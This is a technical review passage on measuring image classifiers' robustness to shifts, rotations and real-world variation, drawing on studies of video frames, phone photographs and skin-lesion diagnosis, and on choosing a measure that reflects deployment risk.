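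The argument is weaker for geometric transformations. A combined shift and rotation has only three parameters, however many pixels the image has, so harmful ones needn't be rare. On CIFAR-10, random pixel noise lowers the ordinary network's accuracy from 94.38 to 91.31 per cent, while an attack lowers it to 1.25 per cent. A single random shift and rotation lowered the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary network from 92.62 to 60.93 per cent. Random tests therefore give better warning of worst-case failures for shifts and rotations than for pixel noise.

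Geometric transformations have few parameters, which also makes quantile accuracy easier to measure. With pixel noise, a tester must estimate *p*(*x*) from samples. Robey and colleagues drew 100 samples per image to measure average accuracy. At ρ = 0.01, an image could fail on one of 100 samples and still pass, so an image that actually fails on 2 per cent of noise draws would pass about 40 per cent of the time. A tester can try all 169 shifts in Michaeli and Soudry's grid, where a tolerance of 5 per cent allows eight failures.

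### Giving more weight to the worst transformations

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use no threshold. They raise the loss under each transformation to a power *q*, average over the transformations and take the *q*-th root:

( E[ loss^*q* ] )^(1/*q*).

The *q*-norm of the loss over an image's transformations, (mean of loss^*q*)^(1/*q*), equals the average loss at *q* = 1 and approaches the highest loss as *q* grows. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.1 on 99 transformations of an image and a loss of 5 on the remaining one. The *q*-norm is 0.15 at *q* = 1, 3.2 at *q* = 10 and 4.8 at *q* = 100. Quantile accuracy at ρ = 0.01 would be unaffected by that one transformation.

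The measure is hard to estimate from random samples when *q* is large, because they mostly miss the few transformations with a high loss. Rice and colleagues instead use a random walk that first samples transformations regardless of their loss, then gradually shifts towards those with a higher loss. The geometric mean of the losses along the walk estimates the measure. They applied this method to the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using mirror reflections, rotations of up to 10 degrees, scales between 0.9 and 1.1 and crops of up to 4 pixels.

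| Training | *q* = 1 | *q* = 10 | *q* = 100 | *q* = 1,000 | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.444 | 2.450 | 4.636 | 4.889 | 5.625 |
| With random transformations | 0.186 | 0.879 | 1.615 | 1.711 | 2.021 |

Plain random sampling underestimated the loss of both networks at *q* = 1,000, giving 3.865 and 1.300. The network trained on random transformations is better at every *q*, so the choice of measure doesn't change how this pair ranks. The last column averages the highest loss that the random walk found on each image, and the true maximum may be higher.

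Rice and colleagues argue that people who ask for robustness usually want something between the two extremes, since the worst case can be a rare event and the average can hide a small but real region of failures. Robey and colleagues accept this but object that nobody knows what a given *q* implies about a network's behaviour, so there is no principled way to choose it. A tolerance of 5 per cent is easy to interpret, but its weakness is the sharp cutoff. Reporting quantile accuracy at several tolerances would show the effect of that cutoff.

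All of these intermediate measures depend on how the tester draws the transformations. A uniform draw from −30 to 30 degrees makes a tilt of 25 degrees as likely as one of 1 degree, and a different distribution would give a different average, quantile and worst-of-*k* rate for the same network. For a worst-case measurement, the tester only has to choose the ranges. Later work on the intermediate measures includes *PRBench* (2025), a standard benchmark for probabilistic robustness, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025), which addresses the case where the tester doesn't know the distribution.

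## Prediction changes in video, repeated photographs and medical images

Every test described so far uses a program to move the image within ranges the tester chose. In everyday use, images differ because the subject moves, the camera shakes or someone uses a different phone, and the differences rarely consist of movement alone. Camera motion also blurs the picture, the light changes, and video compression affects each frame differently. Studies of such images measure how often predictions change in realistic conditions, but they can seldom attribute a changed prediction to a shift or a rotation.

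### Neighbouring frames of a video

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, built two test sets from existing video collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BoundingBoxes. From each video they took one random frame, called the anchor, and up to ten frames (about 0.3 seconds) on either side. A classifier counts as correct on a video only if it is right on all of these frames. This is similar to worst-of-*k*, except that the variations come from the video instead of a random number generator.

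A dog can turn its head away within 0.3 seconds, and a changed prediction is then no sign of instability. Four expert annotators therefore reviewed 71,660 pairs, each with an anchor frame and one nearby frame. They rejected a pair if the motion, background or blur had changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature such as the dog's face was visible in only one frame. They looked at one pair at a time, because people easily miss large changes when watching a sequence. They then discussed all rejected and doubtful pairs together, and kept a pair only if a strict majority judged the frames similar. About 81 per cent of the pairs passed. The resulting test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, cover 1,109 and 2,030 videos.

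The table shows accuracy on the anchor frames and accuracy under the rule that every nearby frame counts.

| Network and training | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, all frames | YTBB-Robust, anchor | YTBB-Robust, all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 67.5 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-50, also trained on JPEG-compressed images | 68.8 | 53.2 | 62.3 | 45.7 |
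| ResNeXt-101, adversarial training | 54.3 | 40.8 | 53.6 | 43.2 |
| ResNet-50, also trained on video frames | 80.8 | 65.7 | 91.4 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames | 84.8 | 70.2 | 92.9 | 84.7 |

Even the best of the 45 classifiers, ResNet-152, lost 14.6 and 8.2 points of accuracy. ResNet-50 became far more accurate when trained on video frames, but it still lost about 15 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust between the anchor and the worst nearby frame. Object detectors, which also draw a box around each object, lost between 12.5 and 15.7 points on the standard detection score. They still lost more than 10 points when only the position of the box counted, so the boxes were unstable as well as the labels.

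The content changes that the annotators removed explain only a small part of the loss. Before the annotators' review, the ResNet-152 lost 16.2 and 10.0 points on the two test sets, less than 2 points more than after the review.

Compression is harder to rule out. Training on JPEG-compressed images didn't reduce ResNet-50's loss, but video compression works differently. A video file stores some frames whole and others mainly as differences from earlier frames (P-frames) or from frames on both sides (B-frames). Shankar and colleagues left out each type in turn and remeasured the ResNet-152's loss on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. It was 14.6 points with all frames, 14.4 without the whole frames, 12.2 without B-frames and 10.2 without P-frames. They conclude that compression is not a significant cause. The drop from 14.6 to 10.2 is not negligible, but it doesn't prove that compression matters, because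 leaving out frames gives the classifier fewer chances to fail, and only 415 of the 1,109 anchors remained in the test without P-frames.

The two scores also don't separate the effects of movement from those of blur or lighting. ImageNet-Vid includes a box around each labelled object in every frame, so a tester could compute how far the object moved and how much its size changed, then check whether failures become more common as these changes grow.

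### Why another video study found a much smaller loss

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, used the same YouTube collection and a similar time span, five frames on either side of the anchor at 15 frames per second. They trained 12 architectures, each once from scratch and once starting from ImageNet weights. For an anchor frame *x*, a nearby frame *x*′ and the true label *y*, they measured

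*R* = P( *f*(*x*′) = *y* | *f*(*x*) = *y* ),

the probability that a classifier is right on the nearby frame if it is right on the anchor. According to Shankar and colleagues, the best classifiers in this study lost only about 3 per cent at 0.3 seconds.

The difference comes mainly from how the two studies count failures. Suppose a classifier is right on ten anchors, each with 20 nearby frames, and wrong on six of the 200 nearby frames. Gu and colleagues' measure is 97 per cent wherever the six errors fall. If an anchor counts as correct only when the classifier is right on all its nearby frames, accuracy is 90 per cent when all six errors are in one video and 40 per cent when they are in six different videos.

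The errors are concentrated in a minority of videos. If each nearby frame had an independent 3 per cent chance of failing, about 46 per cent of videos would contain at least one failure among 20 frames. On YTBB-Robust, the ResNet-152's accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points from 92.9 per cent, a loss of about 9 per cent of the videos it classified correctly at the anchor frame. This comparison is rough because the networks and the selection of frames differ.

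Gu and colleagues used no human reviewers, so some of their failures may come from changed scenes or wrong labels. Shankar and colleagues' annotators rejected about a fifth of the frame pairs they reviewed from this collection and added missing labels to 41 per cent of the accepted anchors.

### One classifier and five phones

Photographs of the same thing can differ even if nothing in the scene moves. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room. The phones photographed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks on the screen from five angles, producing 68,125 photographs. A single trained MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, classified all of them.

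Cidon and colleagues call a picture unstable if the classifier is right on at least one phone's photograph and clearly wrong on at least one other. This excludes pictures that the classifier gets wrong on every phone, even if the wrong answers differ, so the share of changed predictions must be at least as high as the instability. They then varied one step at a time, using raw photographs from the two phones that could save them. To test processors and operating systems, they had five other phones classify identical image files.

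| What varied | Accuracy (per cent) | Instability (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Five phones | 59 to 64 | 14 to 17 |
| Three levels of JPEG compression | 54.0 to 54.5 | 7.6 |
| Four file formats | 53.9 to 55.2 | 9.7 |
| Two programs that turn raw sensor data into a picture | 50.0 and 54.8 | 14.1 |
| Processor and operating system | not reported | 0.6 |

Accuracy barely changed with the compression level, but the classifier was right at one level and wrong at another for 7.6 per cent of the pictures. This instability was 9.7 per cent across four file formats. Each phone has its own hardware for turning sensor data into a picture, but phones don't give full access to this step, so Cidon and colleagues used ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop as substitutes. Instability between the two programs was 14.1 per cent. Adding conditions can't lower instability, so the two programs had a larger effect than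 the four file formats. The true effect of the phones' own processing may be larger or smaller.

Camera position also contributes, because five phones on one mount can't occupy the same place. Their lenses may also show the object at different sizes. Cidon and colleagues leave differences between cameras and lenses to later work, but report that predictions were much more stable across photographs taken from different angles with a single phone than across photographs taken with different phones. This suggests that image processing matters more than small changes of viewpoint in this set-up. Aligning the phones' photographs before classifying them would test this directly.

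In one example from the study, an untouched Samsung phone took two photographs a second apart, and the classifier labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". A study of camera movement should therefore also measure how often predictions change between photographs from a fixed camera, because movement can't have caused those changes. The classifier usually had low confidence on pictures whose predictions changed, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests near-ties between labels. But for some pictures, it was very confident on one phone and not on another.

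### Skin lesions photographed more than once

Small changes can have serious consequences in medicine, where a doctor may act on the prediction. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles (nevi). The networks matched dermatologists on standard benchmarks. The most demanding tests used 101 lesions from patients whom doctors at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco had referred for remote diagnosis. A lesion counted as melanoma if the predicted probability was above 20.9 per cent, the threshold at which the network caught as many melanomas as the dermatologists did.

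The hospital had more than one photograph of 79 of these lesions. The network's prediction differed between photographs of the same lesion for 24 of the 79 (30 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 10 percentage points). Clinics usually photograph a lesion from several angles and at several magnifications, with and without a dermoscope (a handheld magnifier with its own light). The 30 per cent therefore includes the effects of differences much larger than a shift of a few pixels, as well as changes in lighting and focus.

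Young and colleagues also used a program to rotate and mirror single photographs and to change their brightness and contrast. At least one of these changes altered the classifier's answer for 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8 per cent), and on other test sets the share ranged from 6.5 to 22 per cent. These figures combine all four types of change, so there is no separate rate for rotation. The median change in predicted probability was only 0.014, but even a small change alters the answer if it moves the probability across the threshold.

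These results are easier to interpret than similar ones for digits or everyday objects. Rotating an image of a mole never changes the correct diagnosis, whereas rotating a 6 can turn it into a 9. There are also only two possible diagnoses, so whenever the prediction changes, exactly one of the two predictions is wrong.

The networks had seen rotated, mirrored, brighter and darker images during training, which makes the failures more surprising. Young and colleagues suggest that training can cover only some of the infinitely many possible rotations. Averaging the predictions for several altered copies of each photograph did not make the network better at telling melanomas from moles.

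Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, tested three common convolutional architectures on two test sets with several images of each lesion. One set contained artificial rotations and zooms, and the other contained repeated photographs. Predictions from all three architectures changed between images of the same lesion in both sets, so the problem is not limited to one network design or to artificial changes.

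*A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* (Maron, Schlager and colleagues, 2021) describes a related group's public test for such classifiers. It starts from 319 images, 194 of melanomas and 125 of moles, all with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. One altered version, SAM-C, imitates poor image quality. The other, SAM-P, measures how stable predictions are over small changes, as ImageNet-P does for photographs of everyday objects. All four networks tested were vulnerable to both. The biopsies make the labels unusually reliable, but SAM-P can't replace repeated photographs because a program made the changes.

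Doctors can already buy certified classifiers for skin lesions. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues write that it is uncertain how robust such networks are to subtle real-world variation. They set out to test one commercial product on sequential images of the same lesions, which is closer to clinical use than testing on images rotated by a program.

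### Do synthetic scores predict changes in video?

Collecting and reviewing videos takes a lot of work, so a simple synthetic test that predicted the results would help. Gu and colleagues measured how robust their 24 networks were to ten synthetic changes, using the same conditional accuracy as for video, and correlated the results with robustness to video frames. Robustness to small shifts was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.97. They made the shifts by moving the crop within the image, which avoids black borders and resembles what the networks saw in training.

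A high correlation can arise because more accurate networks tend to make fewer errors on both shifted images and video frames, even if the two tests have nothing else in common. In this study, the 12 networks trained from scratch had accuracies of 72.5 to 80.4 per cent, and the 12 that started from ImageNet weights had accuracies of 83.9 to 88.7 per cent. The gap between these two groups alone could produce a strong correlation.

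In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) corrected their measure of robustness for differences in accuracy between networks. They tested 204 ImageNet networks on datasets that included Shankar and colleagues' two video sets. They used 78 ordinary networks to predict a network's accuracy on the worst nearby frame from its accuracy on the anchor frame. A network's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the worst frame minus the predicted accuracy. For example, if ordinary networks with 70 per cent accuracy on the anchors usually reach 55 per cent on the worst frames, a network with the same anchor accuracy that reaches 60 per cent has an effective robustness of 5 points.

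The table compares the two studies' correlations between synthetic tests and YouTube videos. Taori and colleagues correlate effective robustness on the synthetic tests with effective robustness on the videos, and they leave out the ordinary networks.

| Synthetic change | Gu and colleagues | Taori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Small shifts | 0.97 | not tested |
| Colour saturation | 0.96 | 0.27 |
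| Brightness | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | −0.50 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 | 0.53 |
| Elastic distortion | not tested | 0.63 |

The saturation and brightness tests looked like the best predictors in the first study but are among the worst in the second. The studies also differ in their networks, videos and rules for counting failures, so accuracy may not explain the whole reversal. But Taori and colleagues have separate evidence against saturation as a predictor. One of their networks, trained on images with altered saturation, lost only 1 point when the saturation changed, while an ordinary network lost 12. But on video it lost 18 points, almost as many as the ordinary network, which lost 19.

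Taori and colleagues' synthetic tests include no shifts or rotations, which matter most for geometric invariance, and they use neither ImageNet-P nor consistency, so the 0.97 for shifts has no counterpart corrected for accuracy. The closest test they include is elastic distortion, which stretches parts of the picture and has a correlation of 0.63. That correlation may partly reflect one group of networks, those trained adversarially. These networks did better on video than their accuracy would predict, by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, and Taori and colleagues found that they account for the correlation between pixel attacks and video. If they also resist elastic distortion, they would raise its correlation too.

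Adversarial training also allows an indirect comparison between the video results and ImageNet-P, where an adversarially trained ResNet-50 changed its predictions less often than an ordinary one but was wrong more often. On video, the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 lost less accuracy than expected between the anchor and the worst frame, but they were still less accurate than the ordinary network on the worst frames, by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 on YTBB-Robust. Noisy Student, which had a very low mean flip rate, was one of the few highly accurate networks with clear effective robustness on video, at 2.4 and 7.4 points. Flip rates and video results agree in both cases, but two cases are too few to show that one predicts the other.

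Better consistency under shifts does not necessarily help with new photographs. Taori and colleagues also tested networks with Zhang's blur filters on ImageNetV2, a reproduction of ImageNet's test set with new photographs. The filters raised ResNet-18's accuracy on the original test set from 69.8 per cent to between 71.4 and 71.7 per cent, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 fell from 0.5 points to between −0.1 and −0.5. The filters therefore added no robustness beyond what the higher accuracy would predict. ImageNetV2 contains different photographs, not slightly shifted copies, so this result has little bearing on how the filters would perform on video.

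Even if a synthetic test ranks classifiers correctly, its failure rate may be much higher or lower than the real one. In Young and colleagues' study, synthetic changes altered fewer answers (15.8 per cent) than repeated photographs did (30 per cent). In contrast, the plant-disease classifier in *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making* did worse on synthetic changes in lighting than on real ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each class, was between 0.47 and 0.61 on artificially overexposed images and between 0.95 and 0.98 on photographs that really were too bright.

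Synthetic changes can still be useful in training. Cidon and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on photographs from a Samsung phone and measured its instability between that phone and an iPhone. Adding random changes in colour, brightness, contrast and JPEG quality, and penalising changes in the output, reduced the instability from 6.6 to 4.5 per cent without training on any iPhone photographs. Gaussian noise, which does not resemble the difference between two phones, reduced it to 4.8 per cent.

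## Which measurement reflects the risk in deployment

Studies of video, phones and skin photographs measured how often predictions change in use. A classifier's deployment risk is the average harm its failures cause per image, so it also depends on how serious those failures are. A wrong label is a nuisance in a photo album but can be dangerous in a clinic.

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that image *x* reaches the classifier, and *P*(*t* | *x*) the probability that it arrives transformed by *t*. Let *F*(*x*, *t*) be the chance that the classifier fails on the transformed image, and *C*(*x*, *t*) the cost of that failure. Then

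risk = Σ (over *x*) *P*(*x*) · Σ (over *t*) *P*(*t* | *x*) · *F*(*x*, *t*) · *C*(*x*, *t*).

Suppose an app names plants, and every wrong name wastes one minute of the user's time. Users hold the phone straight for 80 per cent of photos, tilt it slightly for 15 per cent and tilt it strongly for 5 per cent. The app misnames the plant in 5 per cent of the straight photos, 10 per cent of the slightly tilted ones and 40 per cent of the strongly tilted ones. The risk is 0.040 + 0.015 + 0.020 = 0.075 minutes per photo. Strong tilts add more to the risk than slight ones, although they are a third as common.

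### What each measure assumes

Testers rarely know all these terms, so every measure replaces some of them with an assumption.

| Measure | Assumed probability of transformations | What counts as a failure | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance score (Manitest, ManiFool) | None, only the nearest harmful transformation matters | A changed prediction | None, the score is a distance |
| Top-1 change probability | One fixed transformation is certain | A changed prediction | Equal for all failures |
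| Consistency | All shifts in the range are equally likely | Two copies with different predictions | Equal for all failures |
| Mean flip rate | All steps in a sequence are equally likely | A change between frames | Divided by AlexNet's flip probability |
| Random accuracy | All transformations in the ranges are equally likely | A wrong prediction | Equal for all failures |
| Worst-of-*k* accuracy | *k* equally likely draws per image | At least one wrong prediction | The same for one failure as for *k* |
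| Grid accuracy | The most harmful transformation is certain for every image | A wrong prediction | Equal for all images |
| Quantile accuracy | All transformations in the ranges are equally likely | Wrong predictions on more than a share ρ of transformations | Zero up to ρ, equal above it |

All these measures also treat every test image as equally likely in use.

The invariance score reflects deployment risk least, because a tester can't convert a distance into expected harm without knowing how often pictures move that far. The mean flip rate weights failures by AlexNet's results instead of by the harm they cause.

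### The case for averages

Hendrycks and Dietterich define perturbation robustness as the probability that a prediction stays the same after a small change, averaged over changes weighted by roughly how often they occur in the real world. The argument for using this average as the risk in deployment has three premises.

1. Most images meet no adversary. Hendrycks and Dietterich compare vision with speech recognition, where researchers pay more attention to street noise, background chatter and wind than to audio that an attacker has altered.
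2. Small changes such as shifts, tilts and blur occur with real frequencies, and the test reproduces them.
3. Every failure costs the same.

If all three premises hold, the risk is the average failure rate multiplied by the harm from one failure. Hendrycks and Dietterich state the second premise in their definition and imply the first in their comparison with speech. They don't state the third, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

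The second premise is open to objection because Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the ten perturbations and their weights without measuring how often cameras shift, tilt or zoom. The choice of weights can change which network looks better. With equal weights for translation, rotation, tilt and scaling, ResNet-50 changes its prediction on 6.7 per cent of steps and VGG-19 on 6.8 per cent. If 90 per cent of the steps are translations and 10 per cent are rotations, the rates are 5.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 4.8 per cent for VGG-19.

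Hendrycks and Dietterich publish a separate result for each perturbation, so a developer who knows how often each one occurs in a particular product can recalculate the average. Reweighting doesn't correct the size of the steps, since a real camera may jump by 20 pixels between frames instead of one. It also ignores any link between an image's content and its transformation. A running dog is more often off-centre than a parked car, but the benchmark moves both in the same way.

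Averages also hide images that always fail. If people use each image once and every failure does the same harm, the total harm depends only on the number of failures. Which images fail matters when some failures do more harm than others. For example, suppose a wrong answer does 100 units of harm on five images out of a hundred and 1 unit on the other 95, and a classifier fails on two of the hundred. If the failures are random, the expected harm is 2 × 5.95 = 11.9 units. It is 200 if both failures are on high-harm images and 2 if both are on low-harm ones. The average failure rate is 2 per cent in all three cases.

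### The case for the worst case

The argument for measuring the worst case starts from Kanbak and colleagues' concern with sensitive applications such as autonomous driving, where a low average error offers little reassurance. They also point out that geometric transformations are more natural than pixel noise, since a change of viewpoint can produce them. A harmful transformation can therefore occur without anyone intending it.

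The definition of risk supplies a further argument. If all the transformations that occur in use belong to *T*, then

risk ≤ highest cost of a failure × worst-case failure rate.

The worst-case failure rate over a set of transformations *T* is at least as high as the average failure rate, however often each transformation occurs, because an average can't exceed the maximum. If 2 per cent of images fail somewhere in *T* and a failure costs at most 1,000 euros, the risk is at most 20 euros per image. An average failure rate can underestimate the risk if the tester has assumed the wrong frequencies. However, the 20-euro limit holds only if the measurement finds every failure, and a grid can miss failures between its points.

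The share of images that fail anywhere in *T* also fits Kanbak and colleagues' argument better than their invariance score does. That score is an average distance, which can be large even when a few images are very fragile.

The worst-case result depends on *T*, since wider ranges produce more failures. An average also depends on *T*, as well as on the weights within it. Ranges are usually easier to justify than weights. An engineer may know that a camera bolted to a factory wall can turn by at most two degrees, without knowing how often it turns by one.

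A more serious objection is that the worst case gives a rare alignment the same weight as a common one. With 169 equally likely shifts, the worst-case error rate can be up to 169 times the average error rate. This objection is weaker when the camera takes many frames. At 30 frames a second, with a random shift in each frame, a single harmful shift would come up about every 5.6 seconds on average.

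*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) questions whether attackers would bother with subtle changes. Altering a stop sign so that a car's classifier misreads it takes skill and may not work, while knocking the sign over always works. Drivers who want to avoid speed cameras can buy a spray that overexposes photographs of their number plate.

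Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unmodified image and hopes the classifier gets it wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on unmodified images makes this attack easier. For example, an attacker who submits random test images would need about 2.8 tries on average to find an error in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from Erichson and colleagues' comparison, and 4.2 in the ordinarily trained one.

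This objection doesn't defeat Kanbak and colleagues' argument, which relies on changes of viewpoint that happen without an attacker. But if nobody is searching for the worst angle, the risk depends on how often that angle occurs. The worst-case rate is close to the risk only if somebody can search for the failure, or if the classifier sees so many views of an object that nearly every alignment comes up. Otherwise it is only an upper limit on the risk.

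### How often an attacker must be present

Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, writes there that it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. He recommends approximating the actual conditions of use. If attackers send a share *q* of the images, the failure rate is

(1 − *q*) · failure rate on ordinary images + *q* · failure rate under attack.

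This gives the share of the time that attackers must be present for a defence to be worth using. In an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, attackers would have to be present at least 7.1 per cent of the time to justify a particular defence against pixel noise. Another defence in the same comparison was never the best choice, however often attackers were present.

Engstrom and colleagues' results allow the same calculation for shifts and rotations. On CIFAR-10, training with random transformations lowered accuracy on original images by 2.60 points and raised grid accuracy by 56.10 points. This training therefore raises overall accuracy if attackers send more than 2.60 / (2.60 + 56.10) = 4.4 per cent of the images. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy on original images by 10.00 points and raised grid accuracy by only 1.48 points, so attackers would have to send more than 87 per cent.

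These thresholds assume that ordinary images have not been shifted or rotated. If they have been, at random, the networks trained on such transformations are more accurate on both data sets even without an attacker, so there is no threshold. The assumption about ordinary images can therefore matter more than the share of attackers.

### A photo classified once

Suppose someone photographs a plant and asks an app for its name. Nobody is trying to fool the app, the user takes one picture, and each wrong name does roughly the same small amount of harm. The risk is the average failure rate multiplied by that harm, so random accuracy is the right measure. Consistency is a poor substitute because the user never compares predictions for two copies of the image.

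The rotations used for testing should be drawn to match the tilts in users' photos. Suppose an image classification app is wrong on 2 per cent of photos tilted by less than 5 degrees and on 20 per cent of photos tilted by 5 to 30 degrees. A uniform draw from −30 to 30 degrees gives an average failure rate of 17 per cent. If 90 per cent of users' photos are tilted by less than 5 degrees and the rest by 5 to 30 degrees, the failure rate in use is 3.8 per cent. A developer could estimate the distribution of tilts by measuring the angle of the horizon in a sample of users' photos.

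### A camera that classifies every frame

A camera mounted on a vehicle or a wall classifies the same object in many frames. If one wrong frame is enough to trigger a false alarm, the relevant measurement is worst-of-*k*, the share of objects misclassified in at least one of *k* frames. A sensible *k* is the number of frames an object stays in view.

Treating the frames as independent draws would greatly exaggerate the risk. Neighbouring frames show the same object in the same light against the same background, shifted by perhaps a pixel or two, so a classifier that gets one frame right will probably get the next one right, and an error tends to persist. Drawing *k* random transformations from *T* removes this similarity.

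A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let *p* be the share of frames that the classifier gets wrong, and let φ be the share of neighbouring pairs in which it is right on one frame and wrong on the other. If its chance of switching between right and wrong depends only on the current frame, then

share of clips with a failure = 1 − (1 − *p*) · (1 − φ / (2(1 − *p*)))^(*k* − 1).

The table applies this to clips of 30 frames in which the classifier gets 1 per cent of all frames wrong.

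| How errors occur | φ (per cent) | Clips with at least one wrong frame (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 1.98 | 26.0 |
| In runs of three frames on average | 0.67 | 10.2 |
| In runs of ten frames on average | 0.20 | 3.9 |
| For the whole clip or not at all | 0 | 1.0 |

The accuracy is 99 per cent in every row, but the share of clips with a failure varies by a factor of 26, so accuracy and flip probability are more useful together. The model treats all objects alike, but real errors are concentrated on some of them, so it will usually overestimate the share of clips with a failure. ImageNet-P's flip probability is not exactly φ, because it includes changes from one wrong class to another.

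A better test samples whole paths instead of separate positions, using either *k* successive frames from a recorded video or a simulated path with realistic camera movement. A camera that shakes or pans for long enough may pass through most of *T*, and the result then approaches the worst case.

The harm from a misclassification depends on how the rest of the system uses the predictions. If a car brakes only when most of the last ten frames contain a stop sign, a single wrong frame does no harm, but ten in a row are dangerous. The measurement should then count a failure only when most of the ten frames are wrong. Classifier errors are only part of the risk, since a self-driving car must also cope with signs that have blown over or were never put up, as Gilmer and colleagues point out.

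### An upload filter

A website may use a classifier to block prohibited images. A user whose picture is rejected can crop it and try again, so they choose the transformation and need only one success. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match. They crop the picture, put a larger background around it or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Cropping is itself an easy method, so the objection that attackers have easier ones does not apply here.

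Worst-of-*k* fits this case too, with *k* as the number of attempts the site allows. If a fifth of the crops of a prohibited image would pass the filter, one random crop passes 20 per cent of the time, at least one of three does 49 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten does 89 per cent of the time. These draws can be nearly independent, unlike a camera's frames, because the user can pick very different crops. A user who learns from each rejection will do better than one who crops at random, so the worst-case rate is the safer figure if attempts are unlimited.

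The site partly controls the number of attempts. Gilmer and colleagues note that a site might ban a user after the first prohibited upload, which would bring *k* close to 1, at least until the user opens another account. But a few attempts can be enough. Gilmer and colleagues attacked what was then the best defence against pixel changes on MNIST by drawing a random line across each handwritten digit. Without any knowledge of the network, they needed a median of six tries to find an error, so the worst-of-6 failure rate was about 50 per cent.

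*T* should include every crop that leaves the content recognisable, a much wider set than shifts of six pixels. The test should use only prohibited images and count a failure only when the filter lets one through. A filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score, so the tester also needs to measure how many permitted images it blocks. The result will also become outdated, because users share the crops that get past the filter and the site can retrain the filter on the ones it catches.

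### A diagnostic image

In a clinic, nobody is looking for the rotation most likely to fool the classifier, and a doctor may take only one or two pictures of a mole. The average over realistic transformations is therefore the right starting point, but the failures need different weights. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, and that a missed melanoma has a weight of 100 and a false alarm a weight of 1.

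| Classifier | Missed melanomas | False alarms | Wrong predictions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 180 | 185 | 680 |
| B | 2 | 360 | 362 | 560 |

Classifier B makes almost twice as many errors as classifier A but does less harm. Averaging the errors over rotated copies of each lesion wouldn't change this, so the tester should report the two types of error separately.

Rotation is one of the few transformations whose real distribution is easy to guess in this setting. A mole has no natural top, so the doctor may hold the camera at any angle. Drawing rotations uniformly from 0 to 360 degrees is therefore probably close to the real distribution, though it would be unrealistic for street scenes.

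The average over all lesions is still not enough, because each patient's risk depends on one lesion. If the classifier gets that lesion wrong at 40 per cent of angles, its answer is not much better than a coin toss. Quantile accuracy at a small ρ, calculated separately for melanomas and moles, counts such a lesion as a failure, but not a lesion that the classifier gets wrong at only one angle in 360. The worst-case rate remains useful to a regulator who wants an upper limit on the error rate that doesn't depend on how clinics hold their cameras.

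### What to report

A reader can apply a published figure to a particular use only if the tester states how it came about.

- **Set and ranges.** The report should list the transformations, their limits and whether the test combined them. For a grid it should also give the step size, and for random draws the distribution and the number per image.
- **Border rule.** The report should say how the test fills empty borders, since the choice at least doubled the rate of changed predictions for the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested with both crops and black frames.
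- **Interpolation.** Kanbak and colleagues cover this and the border in one sentence: they used bilinear interpolation, kept the image size constant and filled empty areas with zeros.
- **Agreement or correctness.** Labels can mislead here. Kanbak and colleagues plot a "misclassification rate", but a footnote defines misclassification as a change of label, so the rate includes predictions that went from wrong to right.
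- **Distribution over images.** Results for typical photographs don't apply to unusual ones. Gilmer and colleagues recommend stating which inputs the system will receive and how much weight each kind of error has. Publishing the share of failing transformations for every image would let others calculate the average, the worst case and any quantile.
- **Search method.** A worst-case figure is only as good as the search behind it. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a stronger attacker appears to do less damage than a weaker one, a sign of a faulty test. Running random draws as well would expose a weak search, like the gradient search in Engstrom and colleagues' study, which did less damage than ten random draws.

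A report could state, "The classifier changed its top-1 prediction for 12 per cent of 5,000 random ImageNet validation images under at least one of 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels, made by moving a 224-pixel crop inside a 256-pixel image." It would only need to add how the program resized the original photographs, because there is no interpolation after the crop.

### What standards bodies ask for

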